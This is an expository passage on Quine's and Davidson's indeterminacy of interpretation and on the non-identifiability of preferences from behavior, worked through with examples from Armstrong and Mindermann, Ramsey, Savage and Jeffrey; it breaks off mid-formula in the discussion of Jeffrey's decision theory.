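# Indeterminacy of interpretation and the non-identifiability of preferences from behavior

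## What are we doing when we say what someone believes and wants?

The indeterminacy of interpretation is the thesis that several incompatible accounts of what a person means, believes and wants can fit all the facts about that person, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. The American philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson developed it from 1960 onwards while thinking about how someone might come to understand a completely unknown language. The non-identifiability of preferences from behavior is a similar mathematical result. It concerns an observer who knows what an agent does, and would do, in every situation, and tries to infer what the agent wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that if the observer assumes nothing about how rational the agent is, any preferences are compatible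 with this behavior. They also argued that favoring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

In this literature, an *interpretation* assigns meanings, beliefs and desires to an agent to make sense of what the agent does. People interpret one another all day, usually without difficulty, but the form of their explanations creates a problem.

### Beliefs and desires come in pairs

In a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons and Causes", Davidson gave the standard modern account of what it is to act for a reason. He held that an action is explained by a "primary reason", which is a desire and a belief that together explain the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a light switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. The action requires both, since a person who wants light but thinks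 the bulb is dead won't flip the switch, and neither will a person who knows the bulb works but likes the dark.

Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses to sort mental states into two groups. A belief ought to match the world, so if someone believes a dark room is lit, the belief is at fault. If she wants the dark room to be lit, nothing is wrong with her desire, and she acts to change the room to match it.

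Davidson added that reasons are causes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that a person may have many reasons for an act and still do it for only one of them. A nephew may have two good reasons to visit his aunt, that she is ill and that she is rich, and go only for the money. Both reasons make sense of the visit, but only one caused it, so a reason can make sense of an action without correctly explaining it.

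An observer who sees only the action knows even less, because one action constrains two unknowns, a belief and a desire. The woman at the switch may want light and believe that the switch works the lamp, or she may want a breeze and believe that it works the ceiling fan. Her action rules out some combinations (wanting darkness while believing that the switch turns on the lamp, if she has no other purpose) but leaves many others possible, much as the equation *x* + *y* = 10 limits pairs of numbers without fixing either one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports that many philosophers who define mental states by how they dispose a person to behave hold a general version of this view, that one cannot specify what it is to have a belief without mentioning desires, or the reverse.

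An observer who already knows what someone wants may be able to infer what they believe, and vice versa. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys economists' and computer scientists' methods for inferring preferences from choices, and describes a study of professional tennis players that inferred beliefs instead. The researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could estimate from the direction of each serve how the player thought direction affected the chance of winning. The assumption that players want to win is very safe, but it did not come from the serves. A player who had been paid to lose, and whose beliefs about each serve's effect on the chance of winning were exactly reversed, would have hit the same serves.

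### Mara's evenings

The rest of the discussion uses a simpler example than tennis. In the evening, Mara always exercises when she is rested and always watches television when she is tired. Here are two interpretations of her behavior.

- **Reading A.** Mara wants to exercise every evening. When she is tired she gives in to fatigue, and so fails to do what she wants.
- **Reading B.** Mara wants exercise when she is rested and rest when she is tired. She always gets what she wants.

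An observer who accepts A and one who accepts B make the same predictions about Mara's evenings, but they would try to help her in different ways. Suppose her flatmate wants her to get what she wants. If he accepts A, he hides the remote control on evenings when she is tired, or signs them both up for a class that charges for absences. If he accepts B, he leaves the sofa free. On her rested evenings, the choice of reading makes no difference to him. If he picks the wrong reading, he either pesters a contented person or stands by while she repeatedly fails at something she cares about.

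He could ask Mara, and in ordinary life that helps. But saying "I wish I had gone running" is also behavior, and it too has more than one possible explanation. She may regret how she spent the evening, or she may want to sound like someone who does. We can therefore suppose that each reading includes its own account of everything Mara says, and that both accounts fit.

Most people probably lean toward A, since giving in to tiredness is familiar. Suppose instead that Mara exercises when she is well and stays on the sofa when she has a fever. The pattern of choices is the same, yet hardly anyone would call the fever evenings lapses. People must therefore be relying on something besides her choices. They rely partly on ordinary medical knowledge of how exercise affects someone with a fever, and partly on a view about whether a sensible person would want to run anyway. It is much less clear where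 an observer gets that view.

Revealed preference, a long-standing method in economics introduced by Paul Samuelson, would lead directly to reading B. The analyst assumes that people choose rationally and infers their preferences from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this is often an acceptable approximation, but object that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. Their objection seems right, so revealed preference alone doesn't establish B. But the objection doesn't support A either, because the two readings disagree about whether Mara failed at anything.

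### Policy, reward function and planner

Armstrong and Mindermann express the disagreement mathematically. Their first notion is the *policy*, the complete rule for what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never arise. Mara's policy, simplified, is to exercise when rested and watch television when tired.

A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by giving a numerical score to each action in each situation. In this set-up, the scores run from −1 to 1. On reading A, exercise scores 1 and television 0 every evening. Reading B keeps these scores for rested evenings and reverses them for tired ones.

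A *planner* connects the two. It is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it holds all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. With *p* for the planner, *R* for the reward function and π for the policy, the relation is

*p*(*R*) = π.

The planner in reading B is perfectly rational, meaning that it picks the action with the highest score in every situation. The planner in reading A does the same on rested evenings, but on tired evenings it returns television whatever the scores are. Applied to its own reward function, each planner yields the same policy of exercise on rested evenings and television on tired ones. In A, exercise is chosen on rested evenings because it scores 1 and television scores 0. In B, the chosen action scores 1 and the other scores 0 on both kinds of evening. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function taken together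 a *planner-reward pair*, and they call the pair *compatible* with a policy when it yields that policy. Both readings of Mara are compatible with her policy.

This scheme has no separate place for beliefs. If Mara wrongly thought that a run on a tired evening would make her ill, that error would be part of her planner, along with everything else that connects what she wants to what she does. The formal pair therefore divides the mind a little differently from Davidson's belief and desire, but the observer still sees the combined result of two unknowns and wants to know one of them.

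Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching the agent for another year would add nothing. Nobody knows a real person's whole policy, but the assumption rules out a lack of data as the reason for any remaining uncertainty about what the agent wants.

Assuming that tiredness gets in the way of what people want, without changing it, would favor A over B. Assuming that people want much the same things from one evening to the next might also favor A, while assuming that people do what they most want to do favors B. Each of these is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, one about what counts as roughly rational, or about which rewards are plausible, that observation alone does not supply. People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share such assumptions.

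### Three ways to be left without an answer

Writers on these questions use three terms that are easy to run together.

*Underdetermination* is a shortage of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. This underdetermination is temporary, because looking in the bag would settle the question, but some philosophers claim that certain scientific theories would remain underdetermined by all the evidence anyone could ever collect. Even then there may be a right answer, just as she bought a definite number of oranges even if the fruit and the receipt are gone.

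*Indeterminacy* is the absence of a right answer. Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, distinguishes it from underdetermination. Suppose two accounts contradict each other but are compatible with all the same possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* presents Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue" and to be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and to be wrong about them. Davidson held that, provided the interpreter sticks to his choice, nothing in the world decides between these readings, so he has not overlooked anything. Whether Davidson was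 justified in saying so depends on arguments that he and Quine gave.

In statistics, an unknown in a model is *non-identifiable* from a kind of data when different values of it predict exactly the same data, so that no amount of such data can distinguish them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example from the practice of asking people which of two language model answers is better. If people split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better but the judges did not pay enough attention to notice. In Xing's model, leaving aside any habitual lean toward one side, the odds of choosing the better answer depend only on the gap in quality multiplied by the judge's attention. A gap of 1 at attention 1 and a gap of 4 at attention ¼ both predict that the judge picks the better answer about 73% of the time. With more votes we could estimate that percentage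 more precisely, but we still could not tell which gap is correct.

But a different kind of data may help. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew how much closer one bar was each time. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of this gap, but response time carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. The task tested perception rather than preference, and hard questions slow people down for more than one reason. Still, the result shows that an unknown can be non-identifiable from one kind of data and leave traces in another.

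The two calculations above prove that Mara's preferences are not identifiable from her policy, because A and B predict the same policy. They do not establish whether there is a right answer. Some further fact about Mara may make A correct, in which case her behavior merely underdetermines the choice. Indeterminacy requires the additional premise that either no fact beyond her behavior bears on what she wants, or the further facts also fail to decide between A and B.

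Philosophers have disagreed about that premise from the start. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter has only behavior to go on, with David Lewis, who in 1974 let the interpreter use all the physical facts about a person, including those inside the head. Davidson held that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn about them, which Byrne's *Interpretivism* treats as a clear case of interpretivism. Lewis asked, in a line Byrne quotes, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He wanted to know what makes it true that a person has certain beliefs and desires, rather than how anyone might find out.

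In Mara's case, this raises two questions. Does anything about her behavior, her brain, or her dealings with the world make one reading right? And could anyone find it without first assuming what counts as a lapse? The answer might be yes to the first and no to the second. Suppose a scan showed signs of inner conflict on Mara's tired evenings and on no others. The flatmate would learn something new about her, but he would still have to decide whether that kind of conflict is a sign of a lapse or just what it is like to want two things and choose the one she wants more.

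## Why did Quine and Davidson think that several interpretations can fit all the evidence?

Mara's flatmate speaks her language, so although he may doubt whether "I wish I had gone running" expresses regret, he knows that "running" means running. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. With no interpreter or related language to help her, she has to work out what their sentences mean from what they do and what is going on around them. Quine called this task *radical translation*. Davidson later developed his own version, *radical interpretation*, in which the observer has to work out what people believe as well as what their sentences mean.

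### "Gavagai"

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. She can't test the guess by waiting for more remarks. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that in fact mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". If people volunteer only one of them at a time, she will never notice that someone who says "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". So she has to ask the speaker about each sentence, in situations she chooses, and see whether he agrees.

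To do that, she needs to know the words for yes and no. She hears "Evet" and "Yok" in answer to her questions but doesn't know which is which. She tries repeating the speaker's remarks back to him, and if he usually answers "Evet", she takes it to mean yes. She also tries each word as a reply to something he has said, and takes the one he receives more calmly to mean yes. These are guesses, and she may have to withdraw them if the rest of her translation goes badly.

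She also has to know that the rabbit prompted the agreement. If she asks whether somebody is away tracking a giraffe, the speaker may say yes all day, whatever runs past. Quine therefore included the prompting in a definition. A stimulation belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, if the speaker would reject the sentence after some other stimulation and then accept it when asked again after this one. Swapping acceptance and rejection gives the negative stimulus meaning, and the *stimulus meaning* is the pair. By a stimulation Quine meant a pattern of light reaching the eye over a short period, plus whatever reaches the other senses, rather than the rabbit itself, since a good fake would prompt the same answer.

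The definition concerns what the speaker *would* say, so it covers questions that nobody ever asks him. In this way it is like a policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, except that it includes only assent and dissent.

After enough testing, the linguist can be confident that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. Quine considered this ordinary induction: she might be wrong, but there is a fact of the matter. The problem arises when she concludes that the *word* "gavagai" applies to rabbits.

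Whenever a rabbit is visible, so are an undetached rabbit part, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and a portion of the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. If "gavagai" applied to any of these instead, the same patterns of light would prompt the same answers. Pointing doesn't settle which is meant, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a rabbit part and a rabbit stage.

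The linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit parts by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, that seems to rule out parts, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But she has to ask the question in his language, so she must already have decided which of his expressions means "is the same as". Suppose she chooses "plok", which really means "belongs to the same animal as". Then she has asked him whether this rabbit part belongs to the same animal as that one, and he has correctly said yes. If she points to the ears of two different rabbits, he will say no, which is also correct on either translation.

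If she asks how many gavagai there are and he looks at one rabbit and says "one", the translator who favors rabbit parts also has to take his number words as counting the animals to which the parts belong. Articles, plurals and the word for "another" need similar adjustments. Quine held that the translator can always compensate in this way, but he admitted that he had no pair of rival manuals for a whole language to show, because producing a second one would mean repeating all the work of translation.

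That leaves a gap in the argument, which critics tried to exploit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the "same gavagai" test, while Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway replied that a translator can always find another reading that passes, however odd. But finding such readings in a few cases does not prove that one always exists.

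### Three people at a table

There is, however, a simple argument for the indeterminacy of reference that doesn't depend on finding compensations one at a time. Davidson came to rely on an argument of this kind. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cy are sitting around a table. Ben is on Ada's left, Cy is on Ben's left, and Ada is on Cy's left. Ada and Ben are asleep and Cy is awake.

On the ordinary scheme, "Ada" refers to Ada and "sleeps" applies to people who are asleep. On a shifted scheme, each name refers to the person sitting on the left of its usual bearer, and "sleeps" applies to anyone sitting on the left of a sleeper.

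| Sentence | Ordinary scheme | Shifted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada sleeps" | Ada is asleep: true | Ben is on the left of a sleeper (Ada): true |
| "Ben sleeps" | Ben is asleep: true | Cy is on the left of a sleeper (Ben): true |
| "Cy sleeps" | Cy is asleep: false | Ada is on the left of a sleeper: false, since Cy is awake |

Let *f*(*x*) be the person on the left of *x*. Suppose a name that used to refer to *x* now refers to *f*(*x*), and a predicate that used to apply to the members of a set *F* now applies to *f*(*y*) for each *y* in *F*. No two people have the same left-hand neighbor, so *f*(*x*) is in the new set exactly when *x* is in *F*. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and", "some" or "every". Relations such as "is taller than" work the same way, with pairs of people in place of single people.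 Even "is the same as" can keep its ordinary meaning, because *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) are the same person exactly when *x* and *y* are.

The two schemes also match no matter who is asleep. If Ada woke up, "Ada sleeps" would become false on one scheme because Ada would be awake, and on the other because Ben would no longer be on the left of a sleeper. As long as the three keep their seats, both schemes give the same answer to every yes-or-no question about sleeping.

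Most people will want to object that "Ada" names Ada because her parents gave her the name and she turns around when someone calls it. That may well be right, but the objection depends on a link between a word and a person, in addition to the truth of sentences. It therefore needs an argument that reference consists in this link and no other.

The shifted scheme would not matter much to Mara's flatmate. It changes what words refer to but leaves each whole sentence true in the same circumstances as before, so nobody who adopted it would treat Mara any differently. Readings A and B do call for different treatment. To show that interpretations can differ this much and still fit all the evidence, Quine needed an argument that whole sentences, not just words, have more than one acceptable translation.

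### The argument from above

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complained that readers had taken the gavagai example as the basis of his doctrine. He wrote that it showed at most that the reference of *terms* is unsettled, since "Gavagai" as a whole sentence has a perfectly good translation. He called the argument from terms "pressing from below". His main argument, pressing from above, starts with physics.

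Quine thought, and expected wide agreement, that all the observable truths together do not settle which physical theory is correct. These truths are all the true reports of what could be observed at any place and time, whether or not anyone was there to look. Two theories could contradict each other and still both fit all of them.

Suppose the linguist meets a foreign physicist. She can match his observation sentences with hers by stimulus meaning, as she did with "Gavagai". For his theoretical sentences she has to rely on what Quine called *analytical hypotheses*, which are guesses that pair his words and constructions with hers. She can check these guesses only by whether they translate his observation sentences correctly. Since A and B imply the same observation sentences, she may be able to translate him as believing A or, with different analytical hypotheses, as believing B.

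Often one translation is much simpler than the other, and she chooses that one. Sometimes both are so clumsy that she concludes he holds neither theory. Quine was interested in the case where A and B each require a few roundabout translations, at different points, and work about equally well. Showing the physicist new data won't help her choose, since both theories fit all the data. Neither will questioning him, because he answers in his own language and she can translate his answers either way. She ends up with whichever system she happened to find first.

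How much indeterminacy follows depends on how much of physics one thinks observation leaves open. Someone who thinks that it leaves open only the most speculative parts has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those parts. Quine thought that it leaves open even ordinary statements about ordinary bodies, but the argument does not establish that.

It is hard to find an example of two acceptable translations that give a whole sentence opposite truth values. Quine mentions one that the American philosopher Gilbert Harman took from mathematics. Set theorists can construe the whole numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann identified each number with the set of all smaller numbers, so 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and the sentence "3 is a member of 5" is true. Ernst Zermelo identified each number after zero with the set containing only its predecessor, so 5 is {4} and the sentence is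 false. Both constructions preserve all of ordinary arithmetic. But Harman and Quine both saw that nobody had a view on whether 3 is a member of 5 before set theorists defined numbers as sets, so the example does not show that two translations can disagree about something a speaker already meant.

### Is this just ordinary underdetermination?

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that Quine had discovered nothing special about language. He argued that every interesting theory goes beyond its data, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees or electrons. Quine (1968), in *Replies*, quotes his complaint that Quine allowed physicists a "tentative theory" but for some reason did not allow linguists one.

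Quine agreed with Chomsky that all possible observations of speech leave the choice of a translation manual open, just as all possible observations of nature leave the choice of a physical theory open. He then asked Chomsky to suppose that we have chosen a physical theory, with its electrons, muons and curved space-time, and that we take as given every truth about nature, including the truths that nobody will ever observe. Quine argued that the choice between translation manuals would still be open. He therefore described the indeterminacy of translation as "parallel but additional" to the underdetermination of physics, and concluded that there is nothing for a translator to be right or wrong about beyond what the evidence of speech settles.

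This clears Quine of the charge that he had simply mixed up the two ideas, but it doesn't show that the additional gap exists. If the truths about nature include truths about what people mean, then someone who knew all the truths about nature would know the correct translation. Quine excluded truths about meaning because of his physicalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that either the physical facts settle a subject matter or there are no facts about it to settle. For translation, he took the relevant physical facts to be facts about how people are disposed to speak. A linguist on Chomsky's side has no reason to accept that restriction and can count a speaker's knowledge of a language among the things in nature that a good theory describes.

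The British philosopher Robert Kirk objected to the same point with a dilemma, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. If the argument from above relies on the argument from below, it is not the independent argument that Quine promised. If it doesn't, Quine has to assume that matching observation sentences is all there is to correct translation, and that several translations meet this standard. But anyone who assumes that has already assumed indeterminacy, so the appeal to rival physical theories adds nothing to the argument.

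The second half of the dilemma seems to me mostly right, but it weakens Quine's argument less than it first appears to. The detour shows how translators who agree about all of nature might still disagree about a foreigner's beliefs, which is hard to picture otherwise, but it can't show that only dispositions to speak bear on meaning. Quine's argument depends on that premise, which he defended on the grounds that people can learn language only from other people's public behavior.

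Kirk also found a smaller error, which matters more for the case of Mara. Quine had said that rival translators would agree in everything they are disposed to say, in both languages, except when they translate. Kirk pointed out that they would also disagree in plain English, over sentences such as "He said that neutrinos lack mass". Quine granted the point and widened the exception to cover reports of what people believe. Two equally good manuals therefore yield equally good but incompatible reports of what someone thinks. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, considered this awkward for common sense, because it means that the belief a speaker expresses by sincerely agreeing to a sentence depends on which manual we use.

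### Solving for meaning

Davidson made the connection between belief and meaning his starting point. He also changed what the observer is trying to produce. Quine's linguist ends up with a manual that pairs foreign sentences with English ones, and a person could memorize such pairs without understanding either language. Davidson's interpreter instead builds a theory that states the conditions under which each sentence is true. For German, it would have consequences like this one:

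"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The form comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who used it to define truth for formal languages. Tarski assumed that the right-hand side translates the left. *Donald Davidson: Philosophy of Language*, another entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Davidson could not assume this, because translation was what he wanted to explain. He required only that every such statement be true. That requirement looks far too weak. Snow is white and grass is green, so it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green.

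Davidson answered that an interpreter has to derive such statements from a theory of the individual words, and a theory that connects "Schnee" with grass will go wrong when a German points to a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". He also required the statements to hold as laws. If snow were some other color, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

The interpreter's evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. But the speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither.

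Suppose a woman looks at a whale and says "That's a fish". As with the speaker who called emeralds "blue", an interpreter can attribute to her either a mistake or an unusual meaning. She may mean what biologists mean by "fish" and be wrong about whales, or she may use the word for any animal with fins that lives in water and be right. Both interpretations predict that she will call whales, sharks and trout fish.

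Suppose she also agrees that whales have gills and that all fish have gills. On the first interpretation, the claim that whales have gills is another mistake, and the claim that all fish have gills is true. On the second, both claims are mistakes, because whales have fins, live in water and breathe air. On either interpretation, she now has two false beliefs and one true one. We might try to improve the second by reinterpreting "gills" as well, but then we would have to see what she says about how seals breathe, and so on.

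Davidson approached this circle with the *principle of charity*, which he described as "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied" (a 1975 paper, quoted by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*). The interpreter assumes that most of what the speaker believes is true, by the interpreter's own standards, and on that basis works out what the speaker's sentences mean. If people hold a sentence true when it is raining and hardly ever otherwise, he takes it to mean that it is raining. Charity rules out the alternative that it means the sun is shining and that these people are always wrong about the weather.

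Quine had already used a milder version of the principle. He thought that when a translation makes people seem very silly, a mistake in the translation is more likely than such silliness. For instance, when an English speaker answers a question with "yes and no", we assume that she takes the question in two senses, not that she is contradicting herself. He would let the linguist use "All rabbits are men reincarnate" to translate a sentence that a whole community firmly accepts, but only if avoiding this would make the rest of the translation manual much more complicated. Davidson went further and thought that an interpreter could not even begin without charity.

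Charity excludes many interpretations but still leaves more than one. As the example of the woman and the whale shows, two interpretations may make a speaker equally right overall while differing about where she goes wrong. Davidson accepted this and thought it harmless, comparing the remaining interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales.

### A third unknown

So far we have assumed that the woman was trying to say what she thought. But suppose she was reading a picture book to a three-year-old. She may use "fish" exactly as biologists do and know that whales are mammals, but want to finish the book without stopping to explain. Her remark could therefore be explained by an unusual meaning of "fish", a false belief about whales, or a desire to get through the book.

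Desire also matters for a more general reason. In a later essay Davidson pointed out that preferences, like actions such as flipping a light switch, reflect both beliefs and desires. So an interpreter can't infer a person's desires from her choices without knowing her beliefs. He can't learn much beyond her simplest beliefs without understanding what she says, and he can't rely on what she says without some idea of what she wants to achieve by saying it. Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together, and he looked for a method in decision theory, the formal study of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of his early work to that field.

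### Doesn't the speaker know what she means?

Many philosophers find this hard to believe because, whatever an observer can find out, I know that by "rabbit" I mean rabbits and not undetached parts of rabbits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes an objection along these lines to Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock. If Quine's argument works for a foreign speaker, it works for us too, since our own words are equally open to rival translations. Then what a speaker means would be indeterminate even for her. The objectors think this is plainly false, and conclude that some premise of the argument must be false too. The natural candidate is the assumption that behavior is the only evidence for meaning.

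Quine had considered a version of this objection, in which a bilingual can tell which sentences of the two languages correspond. He allowed that a bilingual has a system for matching them, and even that it is "somehow in his nerves". But a second bilingual could have a different and incompatible system while speaking each language exactly as the first one does, and nothing would make one of them the better translator. This answers the claim that bilinguals can settle which translation is correct, but the objectors were talking about a speaker's understanding of her own words.

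Some defenders of Davidson have a better reply, which is that what a speaker truly says about her own meaning need not conflict with any of the rival interpretations. Suppose Ada, back at the table, says "By 'Ben' I mean Ben." On the shifted scheme, "Ben" refers to Cy. But the scheme shifts all her other words too, so "mean" now relates each name to the person on the left of its usual bearer, and her remark is still true. Whatever scheme an interpreter uses for Ada's words, he also uses for the words in which she tells him what she means, so she never turns out to be wrong about it.

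I doubt that this will satisfy Searle. He will say that Ada knows that she means Ben, as well as that her remark is true, and that the shifted scheme gets her meaning wrong. It is hard to see how to settle the question, because Ada can only express this further knowledge in more words, and an interpreter can shift those too. Someone who is sure that she knows which person she has in mind will see this as a limitation of interpreters and no reason to doubt the knowledge.

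Even if the objectors are right about meaning, their point doesn't easily extend to desire, because people are often wrong about why they do things. The nephew who visits his rich, sick aunt may sincerely but wrongly believe that he came because she is ill, and Mara may be certain that she wants to exercise every evening and still be mistaken. Her certainty is some evidence for reading A, but it is much less reliable than Ada's certainty that she means Ben.

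## Can beliefs and desires be read off from coherent choices?

Davidson turned to decision theory because the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already solved a smaller version of Davidson's problem. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey asked how an observer who sees only a person's choices could measure the strength of her beliefs and desires. Each choice reflects both, as with the woman at the light switch.

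### Ramsey's coin

Ramsey began with one belief whose strength an observer can determine before he knows how much the person, whom we can call Nora, wants anything. The belief must concern a proposition whose truth makes no difference to her in itself, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Ramsey called such propositions *ethically neutral*. Suppose the observer has seen that Nora would rather have a week in Lisbon than nothing. He offers her a choice between Lisbon on heads and nothing on tails, or the reverse. She would prefer the gamble that gives her Lisbon on the side she thinks more likely, so if she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely.

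In symbols, let *P* be her degree of belief in heads, and let *L* and *N* be the values she puts on Lisbon and on nothing. Her indifference means that

*P*·*L* + (1 − *P*)·*N* = *P*·*N* + (1 − *P*)·*L*,

which simplifies to (2*P* − 1)(*L* − *N*) = 0. Since *L* and *N* differ, *P* must be ½. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, Ramsey's measure of belief presupposes that a person's degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1.

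The observer can now measure desires. He gives nothing the value 0 and Lisbon the value 1, and looks for a prize that Nora wants exactly as much as the gamble on Lisbon. If a weekend in the mountains is such a prize, it is worth ½. If she is indifferent between a concert ticket and a coin toss between the mountains and nothing, the ticket is worth ¼. He can divide the scale as finely as he likes, and then use it to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between the concert ticket and a gamble that yields Lisbon if her brother passes his exam and nothing otherwise, she believes to degree ¼ that he will pass. In general, if she is indifferent between α for certain and a gamble that yields β if *q* is true and γ if it is false, her degree of belief in *q* is (α − γ)/(β − γ).

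But she might enjoy Lisbon more if her brother had passed. Ramsey allowed for this by treating outcomes as complete ways the world might go, so that Lisbon after a pass and Lisbon after a failure are different outcomes with separate values. To measure those values, however, the observer would have to offer Nora a gamble in which the coin decides whether her brother passes, which nobody can do. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reports that Ramsey left some details of his theory unfinished because he thought finishing them would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

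### What Savage proved

Later writers turned this kind of reasoning into *representation theorems*. Such a theorem begins with conditions on a person's preferences, for instance that if she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, she prefers *a* to *c*. It shows that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if she had certain probabilities and utilities and always preferred the option with the higher *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Often the theorem also shows that only one set of probabilities and utilities fits her preferences.

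The American statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. He described an option as an assignment of consequences to states of the world, such as "a dollar if it rains, nothing if it stays dry". According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, he showed that preferences that satisfy his postulates determine a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique up to a linear transformation. The remaining freedom is harmless because it is only a choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

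Savage proved uniqueness only among representations in which a consequence has the same utility in every state, so his result is not a complete solution. Suppose Nora is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. She may think rain has probability ½ and value a dollar equally in both cases, or she may think rain has probability ⅓ and value a dollar twice as much in the rain, when she needs it for the bus.

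| | Probability of rain | Value of a dollar in rain | Value of a dollar when dry | Expected value of the rain ticket | Expected value of the dry ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora values money equally | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Nora values money more in rain | ⅓ | 2 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅔ |

More bets of this kind won't distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a ticket pays *x* dollars in rain and *y* dollars when dry, and each extra dollar within a state adds the same utility. The ticket's expected utility is ½(*x* + *y*) on one account and ⅔(*x* + *y*) on the other. The second is always four thirds of the first, so both accounts rank all tickets alike. In general, an analyst can replace the probabilities of the states with any other nonzero probabilities without changing the ranking, provided he divides the utilities in each state by the factor by which he multiplied its probability.

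Savage required that a person's preference between two consequences not depend on the state. This excludes someone who prefers an umbrella to sunscreen in the rain but sunscreen to an umbrella in the sun. It doesn't exclude Nora, who prefers more money to less whatever the weather. If she actually thinks rain has probability ⅓, an analyst who follows Savage will still report ½. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent people like her, and that we are arguably such people.

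A different sort of choice could help. Suppose Nora holds the rain ticket, doesn't otherwise care about the weather, and believes that a cloud-seeding firm can raise the chance of rain by ten percentage points. She should pay up to 10 cents for this if she values money equally whether or not it rains, and up to about 14 cents if she thinks rain has probability ⅓ and values money twice as much when it rains. But to learn anything from her offer, the observer must already know how much difference she thinks the firm can make, which is another of her beliefs.

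### Jeffrey's looser fit

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a version of decision theory without gambles in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it. In this theory people have preferences between propositions. For example, Nora would rather learn that she got the job than that she didn't. The *desirability* of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable she thinks each is. She learns nothing new from a logical truth, such as "either I get the job or I don't", so Jeffrey gave it desirability 0.

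Jeffrey's theory avoids Savage's assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state, but preferences determine its probabilities less fully. Suppose that for Nora the proposition *A* has probability 0.5 and desirability 1, while not-*A* has desirability −1. The average, which is the desirability of no news, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Now suppose *A* has probability 0.75 and desirability ⅔, while not-*A* has desirability −2. The average is again 0.75 × ⅔ + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. On both assignments, she prefers *A* to no news and no news to not-*A*.

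The general recipe starts from any probabilities *P* and desirabilities *D* that fit her preferences. Choose a number *c* and set

*P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × (1 + *c*·*D*(*X*)) and *D*′(*X*) = *D*(*X*) / (1 + *c*·*D*(*X*)).

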